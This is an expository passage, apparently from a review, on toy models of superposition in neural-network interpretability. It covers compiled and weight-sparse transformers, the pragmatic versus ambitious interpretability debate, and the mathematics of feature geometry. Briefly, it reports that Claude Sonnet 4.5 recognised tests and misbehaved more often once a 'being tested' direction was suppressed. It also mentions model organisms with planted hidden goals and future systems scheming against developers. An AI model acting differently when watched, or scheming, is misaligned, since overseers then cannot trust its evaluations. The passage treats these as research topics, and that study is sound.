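Most of the trade-off in feature geometry also looks practical. As methods improve, researchers can analyse larger networks and build more realistic toy models. The loss of ground truth seems hard to remove. Nobody designed the features of English, so more funding would not give researchers a known set of features to check their findings against when they study a model trained on ordinary text.

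Researchers can train a realistic language model to have a particular trait, such as a hidden goal. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. They know the ground truth only for the trait they planted. Biologists trust mice partly because mice and humans share so much of their biology. The comparison suits these language models fairly well, since a model with a planted goal is otherwise almost the same as the original. It suits toy networks much less, because a toy network and a language model may share little beyond the training method.

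### Models in between

Several kinds of model reduce the trade-off. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. One program calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Of the compiled network's 14 dimensions, twelve hold the input, one records whether the current letter is an x, and one holds the fraction. Researchers therefore know what every dimension means. But the compiler gives each variable its own orthogonal part of the space, so there is no superposition, and the geometry is very different from that of a trained model.

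Lindner and colleagues then tried to make the geometry more realistic by training a compression of the activations into fewer dimensions without changing the other weights. The letter-counting network worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. With eight, the variables it needed mostly kept separate directions, the letters it didn't need disappeared, and the markers for different positions, which never occur together, overlapped. This matched the earlier toy models of superposition. Variables that carry nearly the same information, such as the input letter "x" and the record that the current letter is an x, also shared part of the space.

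Compression was less faithful for a network that sorts numbers. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original compiled network. The original has a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, whereas the compressed network seems to store the place as a single quantity along one direction. Compression made the network somewhat more realistic, but the researchers could no longer be certain that they knew its algorithm.

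*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 transformers that researchers trained to implement known circuits. Their weights are more realistic than those of compiled models. However, the networks are very small and each performs only one algorithm, whereas predicting text involves many. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method, and that advice applies here too.

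Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on real Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they then removed parts of the network until they had the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary dense networks of similar ability.

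One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute the average, so that the network would close a nested list with one bracket when it needed two. The network did make this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability. Supporters of small models hope for results like this, in which a mechanism found in an artificial network predicts an error in ordinary ones. But the ordinary networks were also far from the frontier, so the result provides little evidence about the largest models.

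Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think these models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

Researchers have also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one, using "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. When they carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

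*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually. This isn't true of dense models such as Pythia-70m, a small language model with ordinary training.

Weight-sparse models have another disadvantage for studying feature geometry. Because each neuron can read from only a few dimensions, training pushes features to line up with those dimensions. This makes the algorithms easier to follow, but it probably also removes some of the crowding that researchers want to understand in ordinary networks.

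Small language models such as Pythia-70m and GPT-2 Small are trained on ordinary text in the ordinary way, but researchers do not know in advance which features they should find. These models are easier to study than larger ones because they have fewer parts. For instance, the one-layer model studied by Bricken and colleagues has no later layers between its features and its output, so researchers could see fairly directly which words each feature makes more likely.

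### The case for working on real models

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind, recommends that researchers measure their progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for problems with future ones.

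The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests for misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the work that had gone into them.

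In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admits that Nanda's team learned little in the first half of 2024, when it was improving autoencoders' scores on standard measures, and learned more once it tried to use them. Autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering were better at detecting or changing a concept the researcher had already chosen.

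Google DeepMind advises researchers doing exploratory work to start with something likely to matter from several points of view, such as deception in deployed models. It does not include toy models, GPT-2 Small or artificial model organisms among its suggested starting points, because they are so far from frontier models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. The team accepts that great projects are possible with these models, but asks researchers who use them to make a more convincing case for their goal and proxy task.

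This is a strong argument about how to spend the next few years if the aim is to make advanced AI go well. The team wants its work to produce results within about ten years. It says its framework matters less to people whose goal is scientific understanding, though they still need objective tests.

The Sonnet example is weaker as an argument against studying geometry. Nobody needed a theory of where features lie to subtract one direction. But the team raises the possibility that the direction also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case the edit might have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. The team doesn't believe this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing what else lies along that direction, which is a question about feature geometry.

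Leo Gao, lead author on the weight-sparse transformers work, replied the same week in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, and so wants to know why a method works, since that knowledge is more likely to remain useful or at least to give some warning before the method fails. Gao sees small models as steps towards larger ones, because an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about making an interpretable GPT-2.

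Gao also argues that ambitious work has good feedback, because every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests, which leaves plenty of room to improve. But a test that every method fails can't show which one is better, and Gao accepts that researchers must use weaker tests for now. A commenter on the post doubted the goal itself, arguing that AI systems absorb so much detail from the world that no human could hold it all in mind.

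*I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot* accepts more of the pragmatic programme. It agrees about proxy tasks, but expects artificial model organisms to be better proxies than the natural problems of current models. Future systems may be aware of their situation and scheme against their developers, and it is easier to build those conditions into a model than to wait for them to appear. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a more hostile critique from 2026, predicts that a field which tries to measure both understanding and performance will end up caring only about performance. One reader of the original post asked how Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

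The two sides are closer on feature geometry than this exchange suggests. Google DeepMind lists superposition among the topics that have stayed relevant for years and across different architectures. It also accepts a successful prediction about a model's behaviour as a proxy task. A toy model built on Mendel's advice starts from a hypothesis about large models, so it should supply such a prediction. The two sides still disagree mostly about how long someone may work on a toy model before testing the prediction on a real one. For exploratory work, the DeepMind team aims for two weeks.

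### What research agents change

AI agents that can do research are changing how much work it takes to study both small and large models. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. They expect the circuits behind complex behaviour in more capable models to be so large that people may need automated help to understand them. They also suspect that automation is held back by a lack of simpler parts in which to describe a computation, and hope that sparse circuits will provide them. Google DeepMind reports that agents can already do some kinds of investigation on large models.

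A commenter on Gao's post concluded that an agenda is promising enough to support if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour, even if its results so far are very limited. The complete analysis of small networks looks more promising by that standard than by the two-week check.

Agents probably cut the cost of studying toy models by a larger factor than the cost of studying large ones, because labour is nearly the whole cost of toy-model research, while experiments on large models also use a lot of computing power. An agent can also check its explanation of a toy model against the known answer and try again without human supervision. With a large model, someone still has to judge whether the explanation is right.

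The same speed makes it easier to find a toy model that fits by chance. An agent could try a thousand toys overnight and report only the one that produced a circle of months, so researchers who use agents this way will need to record the other 999.

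## What did the first toy model of superposition show?

Much of the argument about toy models concerns one family that Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published in September 2022. Researchers already suspected that real networks use superposition, but Elhage's team knew of no unambiguous demonstration. So they built a network simple enough that superposition would be obvious if ordinary training produced it.

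### The model and what it idealises

The input is a list of n numbers, x, with one number for each feature. A feature is absent with probability S, in which case its number is 0. Otherwise its number is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional activation space, so h is a sum of feature directions, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature's direction, which gives a reading for each feature. The network then adds a constant, the bias bᵢ, to each reading and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W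 and b to reduce the loss:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

This is the squared error on each feature, multiplied by that feature's importance Iᵢ and added up over all features and inputs.

The list x stands for the activity of an imaginary larger network that has a separate neuron for every feature. Most of the entries in x are zero because features in language and images tend to be sparse. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution of values arbitrary. The basic experiments make every feature independent of the others, which keeps the mathematics simple.

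A feature's importance represents how much detecting it helps the rest of the network. For example, detecting floppy ears helps a lot in a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds. In a real network, how much a feature helps depends on the task and on what other information the network has, but in the toy model the researcher sets importance as a number.

The ReLU at the end stands for the later layers that would use the features, because those layers are nonlinear too. The bias supplies the average value as a guess for any feature the network has dropped, and a slightly negative bias removes weak false readings of the other features.

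The toy model probably differs most from a language model in its loss. A language model is trained to predict the next token and can discard anything that doesn't help, while the toy model is trained only to return the value of every feature. Relations between features, such as Tuesday coming after Monday, therefore don't help the toy model, and Mendel thinks superposition fails to explain these relations.

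### Why the ReLU matters

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU. Earlier work on linear networks suggests that the loss then behaves like a sum of two terms:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of feature i's direction. The left-hand term falls to zero as that length approaches 1, so it measures the benefit of representing the feature. The right-hand term is interference, and it grows whenever two directions aren't at right angles. In a linear network, the benefit of representing an extra feature never outweighs the interference it adds, so the best solution is to store the m most important features at right angles and ignore the rest, much as PCA would.

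With the ReLU, when only feature i is present and has the value 1, the interference it causes in feature j becomes Iⱼ·ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². With no bias, this is zero if the dot product is negative, so two features whose directions are more than 90° apart don't interfere unless they occur together. A negative bias also removes the interference when the dot product is slightly positive.

The trained networks stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse, meaning usually absent. One network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, superposition appeared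 first among the less important features and reached the most important ones only when features were very sparse. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed the same pattern.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows why the changes are sudden. It has two features, A and B, and one dimension. A has importance 1, and B has importance r, which is at most 1. Each feature is present independently with probability p, and the model has no bias term.

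Suppose the network uses the dimension for A and drops B, with weights of 1 and 0. It then reproduces A exactly and always outputs 0 for B. The average square of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the expected loss is rp/3.

Now suppose the model stores both features as opposites, using weights of +1 and −1. The hidden number is A's value minus B's. If only one feature is present, both outputs are right. If A is present at 0.7 and B at 0.2, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2. The error on each feature is the smaller of the two values, and the average square of the smaller of two such numbers is 1/6. Both features are present with probability p², so the expected loss is (1 + r)p²/6.

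Sharing the dimension wins when (1 + r)p²/6 is less than rp/3, which means when p is below 2r/(1 + r). For r = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.18:

| Probability p | Loss from dropping B | Loss from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0017 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.0073 |
| 0.3 | 0.0100 | 0.0165 |

If A and B are equally important, the threshold rises to 1, so sharing is better unless both features are always present. In the version that Shi and colleagues worked out, where a present feature always has the value 1, the threshold was one half, so the result depends on the details of the data even in a model this small.

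This calculation compares only two of the network's possible solutions. A network that drops B does better if it outputs B's average value, p/2, instead of 0. That lowers the threshold for r = 0.1 from 0.18 to 0.16. The network can also give B an intermediate weight. If A's weight stays at 1 and there is no bias, the best weight for B jumps from 0 to about −0.7 when p falls below roughly 0.20. Both refinements move the threshold slightly, but the best solution still changes abruptly there.

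Elhage and colleagues call this jump a phase change. At the threshold the two options have the same loss but completely different weights, so a tiny change in p can abruptly change the best solution. The lowest achievable loss doesn't jump, but in the two-option calculation its slope halves as p rises past the threshold. Physicists call this kind of change first-order.

To test this, the researchers varied the importance of B from a tenth of A's to ten times A's, and how often the features were present from 100% to 1% of the time. They trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The results largely matched a map they calculated from formulas for three candidates: drop A, drop B, or store the two as opposites. They found similar sharp borders with three features in two dimensions. They thought this was good news for interpretability because it suggests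 that superposition can disappear completely under the right conditions instead of just fading.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

The solutions become more varied when there are more features. Elhage's team gave networks 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured how many dimensions each network used per feature it represented. This number fell as the features became sparser, but it stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsity, where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions.

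Geometry suggests why one half is special. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be 90° or more apart, and opposite pairs along perpendicular axes reach that limit. A network can therefore store up to two features per dimension, or half a dimension each, without interference on inputs that contain only one feature. If it stores more, some directions must overlap positively, as in a pentagon, where neighbouring directions are 72° apart. Networks that stored more had a slightly negative bias, which removed the resulting false readings, and slightly longer directions, which compensated for the bias.

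An average can hide differences between features, so the researchers defined the dimensionality of a single feature:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is feature i's direction rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature. The denominator adds up the squares of how far every feature, including i itself, extends along that direction, so it measures how many features share it. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and one the network does not represent has D = 0. In a triangle, each feature overlaps with itself by 1 and with the other two by −½. Squaring these overlaps gives D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔.

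When the researchers plotted the dimensionality of every feature at many levels of sparsity, the points gathered at a few fractions:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube-like shape with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

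These are uniform polytopes, shapes in which every corner has the same surroundings. If k features share d dimensions evenly, each has a dimensionality of d/k, which gives the fractions in the table. The plateaus occur because a network keeps the same shape over a range of sparsity levels and then switches to another.

Several of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. Five electrons form a triangular bipyramid, two pyramids joined at a triangular base. When five features formed this shape, three had a dimensionality of 2/3 and two had 1/2, and the networks showed no plateau at 3/5, the value each would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally. The values differ because a bipyramid consists of a triangle in one plane and an opposite pair on a line perpendicular to it, and these two groups don't interfere with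 each other. This probably helps explain why a network with 30 dimensions produces shapes that fit in one, two or three, since splitting features into many small groups at right angles limits how many can interfere at once.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of the structure they found seemed "too elegant to be true" and might well be specific to their model.

### Unequal and correlated features

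The polytopes depend on all the features being alike. In one experiment, five features, each present 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When the researchers made one feature more common, the others moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite features, with the rare feature left out. This is another phase change, because the losses of the two shapes cross at that point. Training often got stuck in the worse shape, so the researchers had to fit each network several times and keep the best.

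Correlations between features also affected their arrangement. Elhage and colleagues created sets of features that were always present or absent together, like idealised versions of fur, ears and eyes in photographs of animals. In two dimensions, the members of each pair were at right angles when there were two pairs, and side by side in a hexagon when there were three. If the features were also common, the network stored only the sum of each pair. All three pairs merged in this way when each was present between about 25% and 50% of the time, and none did when they were present less than 5% of the time. Features that never occurred together went in opposite directions, where they can share a dimension without any error.

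In a larger case, two sets of ten correlated features shared ten dimensions. The features within each set were almost perpendicular to one another, and nearly all the overlap was between the two sets. If language models did the same, PCA would work well on a narrow range of text, because the features active there would barely overlap.

That prediction fits poorly with the clusters of features that Bricken and colleagues later found in a language model. But the correlations in these experiments are all-or-nothing, unlike those in text, and networks trained on real word statistics arrange their features differently.

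### Jumps during training

The dimensionality of features also changes abruptly as a network learns. In one network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, the loss dropped suddenly when some features jumped from one dimensionality to another. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models might be made up of many small jumps like these.

Chen, Lau, Mendel and colleagues (2023) worked out part of the mathematics behind the jumps in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They studied the extreme case of sparsity, where every input contains exactly one feature, and derived an exact formula for the loss. For models with two hidden dimensions, they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the loss is flat and training can slow down or stop.

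With six features, a hexagon has a lower loss (0.048) than a pentagon that leaves one feature out (0.069), but it is more complex in that it fixes three more parameters, two coordinates and a bias. Chen and colleagues found that training tended to move from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss, and that each drop in loss came with a rise in complexity. This explains the staircase in the toy model fairly well, but the exact formula holds only if no two features ever occur together.

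The hexagon also shows how much the shapes depend on the data. Elhage's team had noted that their networks would not arrange six independent features as a hexagon, but a hexagon does better than a pentagon when no two features are ever active at once.

### From storing features to using them

Elhage and colleagues also tried adding a ReLU to the hidden layer, as in most neuron layers of real networks. This gives individual neurons a special role, and features began to line up with them. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature, and when they were sparse, each neuron represented several. But the network was still only copying its input, which doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer. When the hidden layer had biases, training made them positive, so that the neurons were never cut off at zero and behaved as if the ReLU weren't there. Elhage's team considered this a serious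 weakness of the ReLU version.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes networks trained to compute the absolute value of each feature. This is easy with two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. But networks with 40 neurons and 100 sparse features learned to approximate it for more than 40 features. Many neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others, and researchers have described many neurons in language models the same way. The resemblance is encouraging, though a network could develop such neurons for other reasons.

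Superposition also made the copying networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Each feature's reading includes a little of many others, so an attacker can shift it a lot by making small changes to all of those others. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to conclude that superposition explains why such attacks work on real networks.

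### How far has the model been solved?

Since 2022, mathematicians and machine-learning researchers have explained a large part of the model. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) explain the plateaus using the frame operator, F = WWᵀ. Applying F to a vector v gives the sum of all the feature directions, each scaled by its dot product with v. Relabeling the features doesn't change F, though it does change the table of overlaps, WᵀW. The eigenspaces of F are the parts of activation space where F stretches vectors without turning them. The eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching, and it measures how crowded that part of the space is.

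Their main theorem assumes that the network uses its full capacity, meaning that the features' dimensionalities add up to m, the maximum possible. Every feature the network represents then lies entirely inside one eigenspace, so FWᵢ = λWᵢ. The proof gives an upper bound for each feature's dimensionality and shows that these bounds add up to m. If the dimensionalities also add up to m, each must equal its upper bound, which happens only when the feature lies in a single eigenspace.

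Features in different eigenspaces are at right angles, so they can't interfere with each other. Features within one eigenspace form a tight frame, which means that together they cover every direction in it equally. For example, Ivanov and colleagues put rock, paper and scissors at the corners of a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails at opposite ends of a perpendicular line. The plane's eigenvalue is 3/2 and the line's is 2. A feature's dimensionality is its squared length divided by the eigenvalue, which gives the plateaus of 2/3 and 1/2.

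To check the assumption, they trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. In each network, the features' dimensionalities added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions, falling slightly short when features were very sparse. They didn't prove that training must produce this result, and they have confirmed full capacity only in toy models.

Ivanov and colleagues describe the result as a complete account of the geometries in the toy model, which seems too strong because a single tight frame of all 1,024 features across 512 dimensions would also satisfy the theorem, and there are infinitely many such frames. The theorem explains why a group of k equally long features in d dimensions has a plateau at d/k, but not why the groups in the 2022 experiments were so small.

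Other researchers have studied very large versions of the model, where individual shapes matter less. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) derived the loss in this limit by assuming a solution that treats all features alike. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (September 2026), Guo, Liu and Gore asked whether such a network represents every feature. They trained networks with 10,000 features, with an average of 50 present in each input, and varied the width m.

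In narrow networks, some features had directions of ordinary length and the rest had lengths close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished one feature from another. Wider networks represented a larger share of the features, and above a critical width they represented all of them. Guo and colleagues call these the phases of partial and full representation. The critical width grows roughly as E·log(n/E), where E is the average number of features present, so it is on the order of 265 for these networks. When some features were more common than others, the network represented the common ones first and had to be wider to represent every feature.

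The share of features represented rises smoothly to 100%, whereas the phase change in the two-feature example is a jump. These results are compatible because a narrow network has thousands of features, which don't all become represented at once. Each feature is still usually either fully represented or not represented at all.

The explanation also resembles the two-feature example. Dropping a feature adds loss in proportion to how often the feature occurs, whatever the network's width. Keeping it adds loss that grows with the number of other features present and shrinks as the network gets wider. At the critical width, the two losses are similar. Guo and colleagues also show that when features are rare and independent, stopping at m perpendicular features is never optimal, because adding another feature opposite an existing one reduces the total loss.

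Their theory treats interference as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution and leaves out the polytopes. It still predicts the loss well, including how the loss depends on width, and researchers have since compared the width prediction with language models. At this scale, the fine geometry apparently has little effect on the network's performance. The paper lists the noise approximation as a limitation, along with its simple treatment of correlations and its reliance on the linear representation hypothesis.

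Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, studied what the formula ReLU(WᵀWx + b) can do with well-chosen weights rather than trained ones. They also made the task easier by using features that are either 0 or 1 and requiring the output only to show which are present, not to match their values. If the directions are spread evenly and overlap little, the formula almost always succeeds on random inputs with up to about d/log n features present, where d is the number of dimensions. Success on every possible input is guaranteed only with up to about √d features present.

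For example, 50 directions can fit into 25 dimensions so that every pair has an overlap of exactly 1/7 or −1/7. The theorem then guarantees success on every input with up to three features. The paper also shows an input with six features on which the method succeeds, though it would fail on some other inputs with only four.

Random directions do nearly as well as the most carefully arranged ones. With high probability, they guarantee success up to about √(d/log n) features, compared with √d for the best arrangement. This is good evidence for the claim Mendel disputes, that almost any arrangement works, as long as the network only has to store independent features and read them back.

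### From the toy model to language models

The 2022 experiments showed that superposition can arise from ordinary training, without anyone designing the pentagons or programming the network to overlap its features. It arose when the features were sparse and outnumbered the dimensions, the network had a nonlinearity that could remove interference, and the loss rewarded recovering as many features as possible. Large language models plausibly meet versions of all these conditions, so superposition became a much more credible explanation for their confusing neurons.

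The experiments couldn't show that language models arrange their features as the toy model does. Elhage and colleagues checked the toy model against earlier observations of real neurons. It agreed with them, but those observations didn't include the angles between features. They expected superposition itself to occur in real networks but were "much more uncertain" about the geometry and the jumps in training.

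The pentagon experiment gives a reason to doubt that regular shapes are common in language models. Making one feature 2.5 times rarer than its neighbours was enough to destroy the pentagon, and the frequencies of words and topics in ordinary text differ by factors of many thousands.

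## Can the statistics of text explain the shapes found in language models?

The pentagons and triangles that Elhage's team found in 2022 came from artificial features that were equally common and mostly independent. Some words are more common than others, and many tend to occur together, so Prieto and colleagues kept the same architecture, with its single weight matrix and final ReLU, but used real words as its input.

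Their main data came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and other very common function words, and looked at stretches of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They turned each stretch into a "bag of words", a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which words occurred in it, but not their order or frequency. The network had to compress each list into a few hundred numbers and then rebuild the list from them.

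The words are still the ground truth, but nobody chose which ones occur together. This answers only part of the complaint that whoever builds a toy model decides what it will show, because each word still enters the network as a separate number.

### When interference helps

The network's output for word i has two parts inside the ReLU, apart from the bias:

f′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²·fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)·fⱼ + bᵢ)

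Here fᵢ is 1 if the word is in the passage and 0 if it isn't, and wᵢ is the word's direction. The first term is the signal from the word itself. The sum is interference from the other words present, which the 2022 account treats as noise to be removed. But if words i and j usually occur together, a positive overlap between their directions raises the reading for i on just the passages where it should be high. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

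In the smallest case, two words always occur together and share a single dimension. If each has a weight of 1/√2 (about 0.71), then when both are present, each word's reading is 1, with ½ from its own signal and ½ from the other's. A word on its own would give a reading of only ½, but this causes no error because the two never occur separately.

Real words sometimes appear without their usual companions. If the first word occurs alone, both readings are ½, so the second word is a false positive. A bias of −½ would remove it but would also halve the correct readings when both words are present. The trained network makes a similar compromise for "Christmas". The word gets a reading of only 0.2 when it is presented alone. Words such as "December" push the reading closer to 1, and the bias and ReLU suppress it in passages about December that don't mention Christmas.

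The reconstruction of "Beatles" depends even more on the surrounding words. "Beatles" is too rare to have a direction nearly to itself, and the network hardly reconstructs it on its own. In real passages, though, its R² is above 0.5. In 81% of the held-out passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better with the rest of the passage than without it.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favors the constructive solution. To filter out interference, a network needs a direction of length about 1 for every word it represents, so the sum is roughly the number of words. The constructive solution keeps only the m directions along which the data vary most, as PCA would, so the sum is m. In the two-word example the sums are 2 and 1. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions they would be 10,000 and 200. A tight bottleneck also favors the constructive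 solution, probably because thousands of words in a small space create more interference than a ReLU can remove.

Consistent with this, with 200 dimensions, verbs, proper names and words for sports formed distinct groups on a UMAP plot. With 800 dimensions the groups were weaker, and adding weight decay restored them.

The circle of months is already in the data, since applying PCA directly to the month entries of the word lists produces one without any network. The network also arranges the months in a circle, and a linear decoder, with no ReLU, recovers them with an R² of 0.98 even though no two of their directions are orthogonal. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. A feature is in non-linear superposition if some decoder can recover it but no linear one can.

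In a network with 800 dimensions and a looser threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 presumably fell short of the threshold with either kind of decoder. Nearly nine in ten of the words in superposition therefore needed a ReLU. The account from 2022 covers more of this network than a reader might expect from the attention given to the months.

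Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed sensible clusters. In the 200-dimensional network, the science words divided into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network could only partly reconstruct many of them. A word's position near related words is therefore poor evidence that a network represents that word accurately.

The bag-of-words model is sensitive to size, like the ring of twelve artificial features. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became orthogonal and their circle disappeared, while the first ten Roman numerals kept an ordered shape for longer. Prieto and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to list, at each position in a text, the words that had appeared so far, and again found clusters and a circle of months. The transformer's architecture is closer to a language model's, but it was still trained to remember words rather than predict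 them.

### Presence and value

Correlations can't explain every circle, because networks that learn modular addition arrange numbers in circles even when no two numbers in the data are correlated. Prieto and colleagues address this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether the current token is "cat". A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear probe can read off, such as latitude.

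Months and map coordinates get their shapes in different ways. A network can detect "January" and "February" without placing their directions close together, so any order among the months has to come from correlations and a shortage of dimensions. A network that stores latitude and longitude has a map even without superposition, because plotting cities along those two directions plots their coordinates.

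The second example, after the network that learned the directions between American cities, is a network that adds whole numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. Its value-coding features are sines and cosines of angles on that clock. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when the researchers kept only these features in the representation of each number, and to 3% when they removed only these features. Random guessing would score just under 1%.

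The researchers suggest telling the two kinds of geometry apart by checking whether the arrangement of features matches the pattern of which features occur together. This works in their toy models, where they could remove the correlations, but in a language model both explanations often predict the same shape. For example, months could form a circle because they occur together in calendar order, or because the model uses the circle to work out which month comes five months after November. Finding out whether models do compute with their circles requires experiments on the models themselves.

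### From co-occurrence to a circle

The bag-of-words experiments show that real correlations are enough to produce a circle, but they don't explain why the shape is a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle mathematically. Its proofs concern word embeddings of the kind that became popular in 2013, which learn only from how often words occur near each other.

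Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. If the words were independent, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M\* is a table that measures the departure from this:

M\*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Each entry in the table is between −2 and 2. It is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and ⅔ if they appear together twice that often. Karkada and colleagues calculated the table for 25,000 words from English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart and giving closer pairs more weight.

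They rely on an earlier result that training such embeddings is approximately the same as choosing vectors whose dot products match the entries of M\* as closely as the number of dimensions allows. Understanding M\* is therefore enough to predict where words lie.

The next step is to assume that, for a family of words such as the months, an entry depends only on how far apart the two words are, so January and February have the same entry as June and July. This property, called translation symmetry, reduces the entries for the 66 pairs of different months to six values, one for each gap from one month to six. In Wikipedia text, the entries follow this rule closely and shrink roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

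Symmetry leads to waves by a short calculation. Number the months j = 1 to 12, let C(d) be the entry for months d places apart, and give month j the value cos(kj), choosing k so that the wave fits a whole number of times into the year. Multiplying the table by this list of values gives, at month j,

Σ C(d)·cos(k(j + d)) = cos(kj)·Σ C(d)·cos(kd) − sin(kj)·Σ C(d)·sin(kd)

where each sum runs once around the year. The last sum is zero, because C(d) is the same for a gap forwards and a gap backwards while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector of the table and the constant is its eigenvalue.

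The sine and cosine waves of the same frequency have the same eigenvalue, so the waves, known as Fourier modes, come in pairs. PCA of the embeddings uses these waves as coordinates, and those with the largest eigenvalues account for the most variance. If the pair with one cycle per year has the largest eigenvalue, each month's first two coordinates are a cosine and a sine that place the months on a circle.

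### Four seasons

The whole argument fits into a table with four rows. Suppose that a season's entry with itself is a, with a neighbouring season b, and with the opposite season c:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | a | b | c | b |
| Summer | b | a | b | c |
| Autumn | c | b | a | b |
| Winter | b | c | b | a |

Each row is the one above it moved one place to the right. The waves that fit are these:

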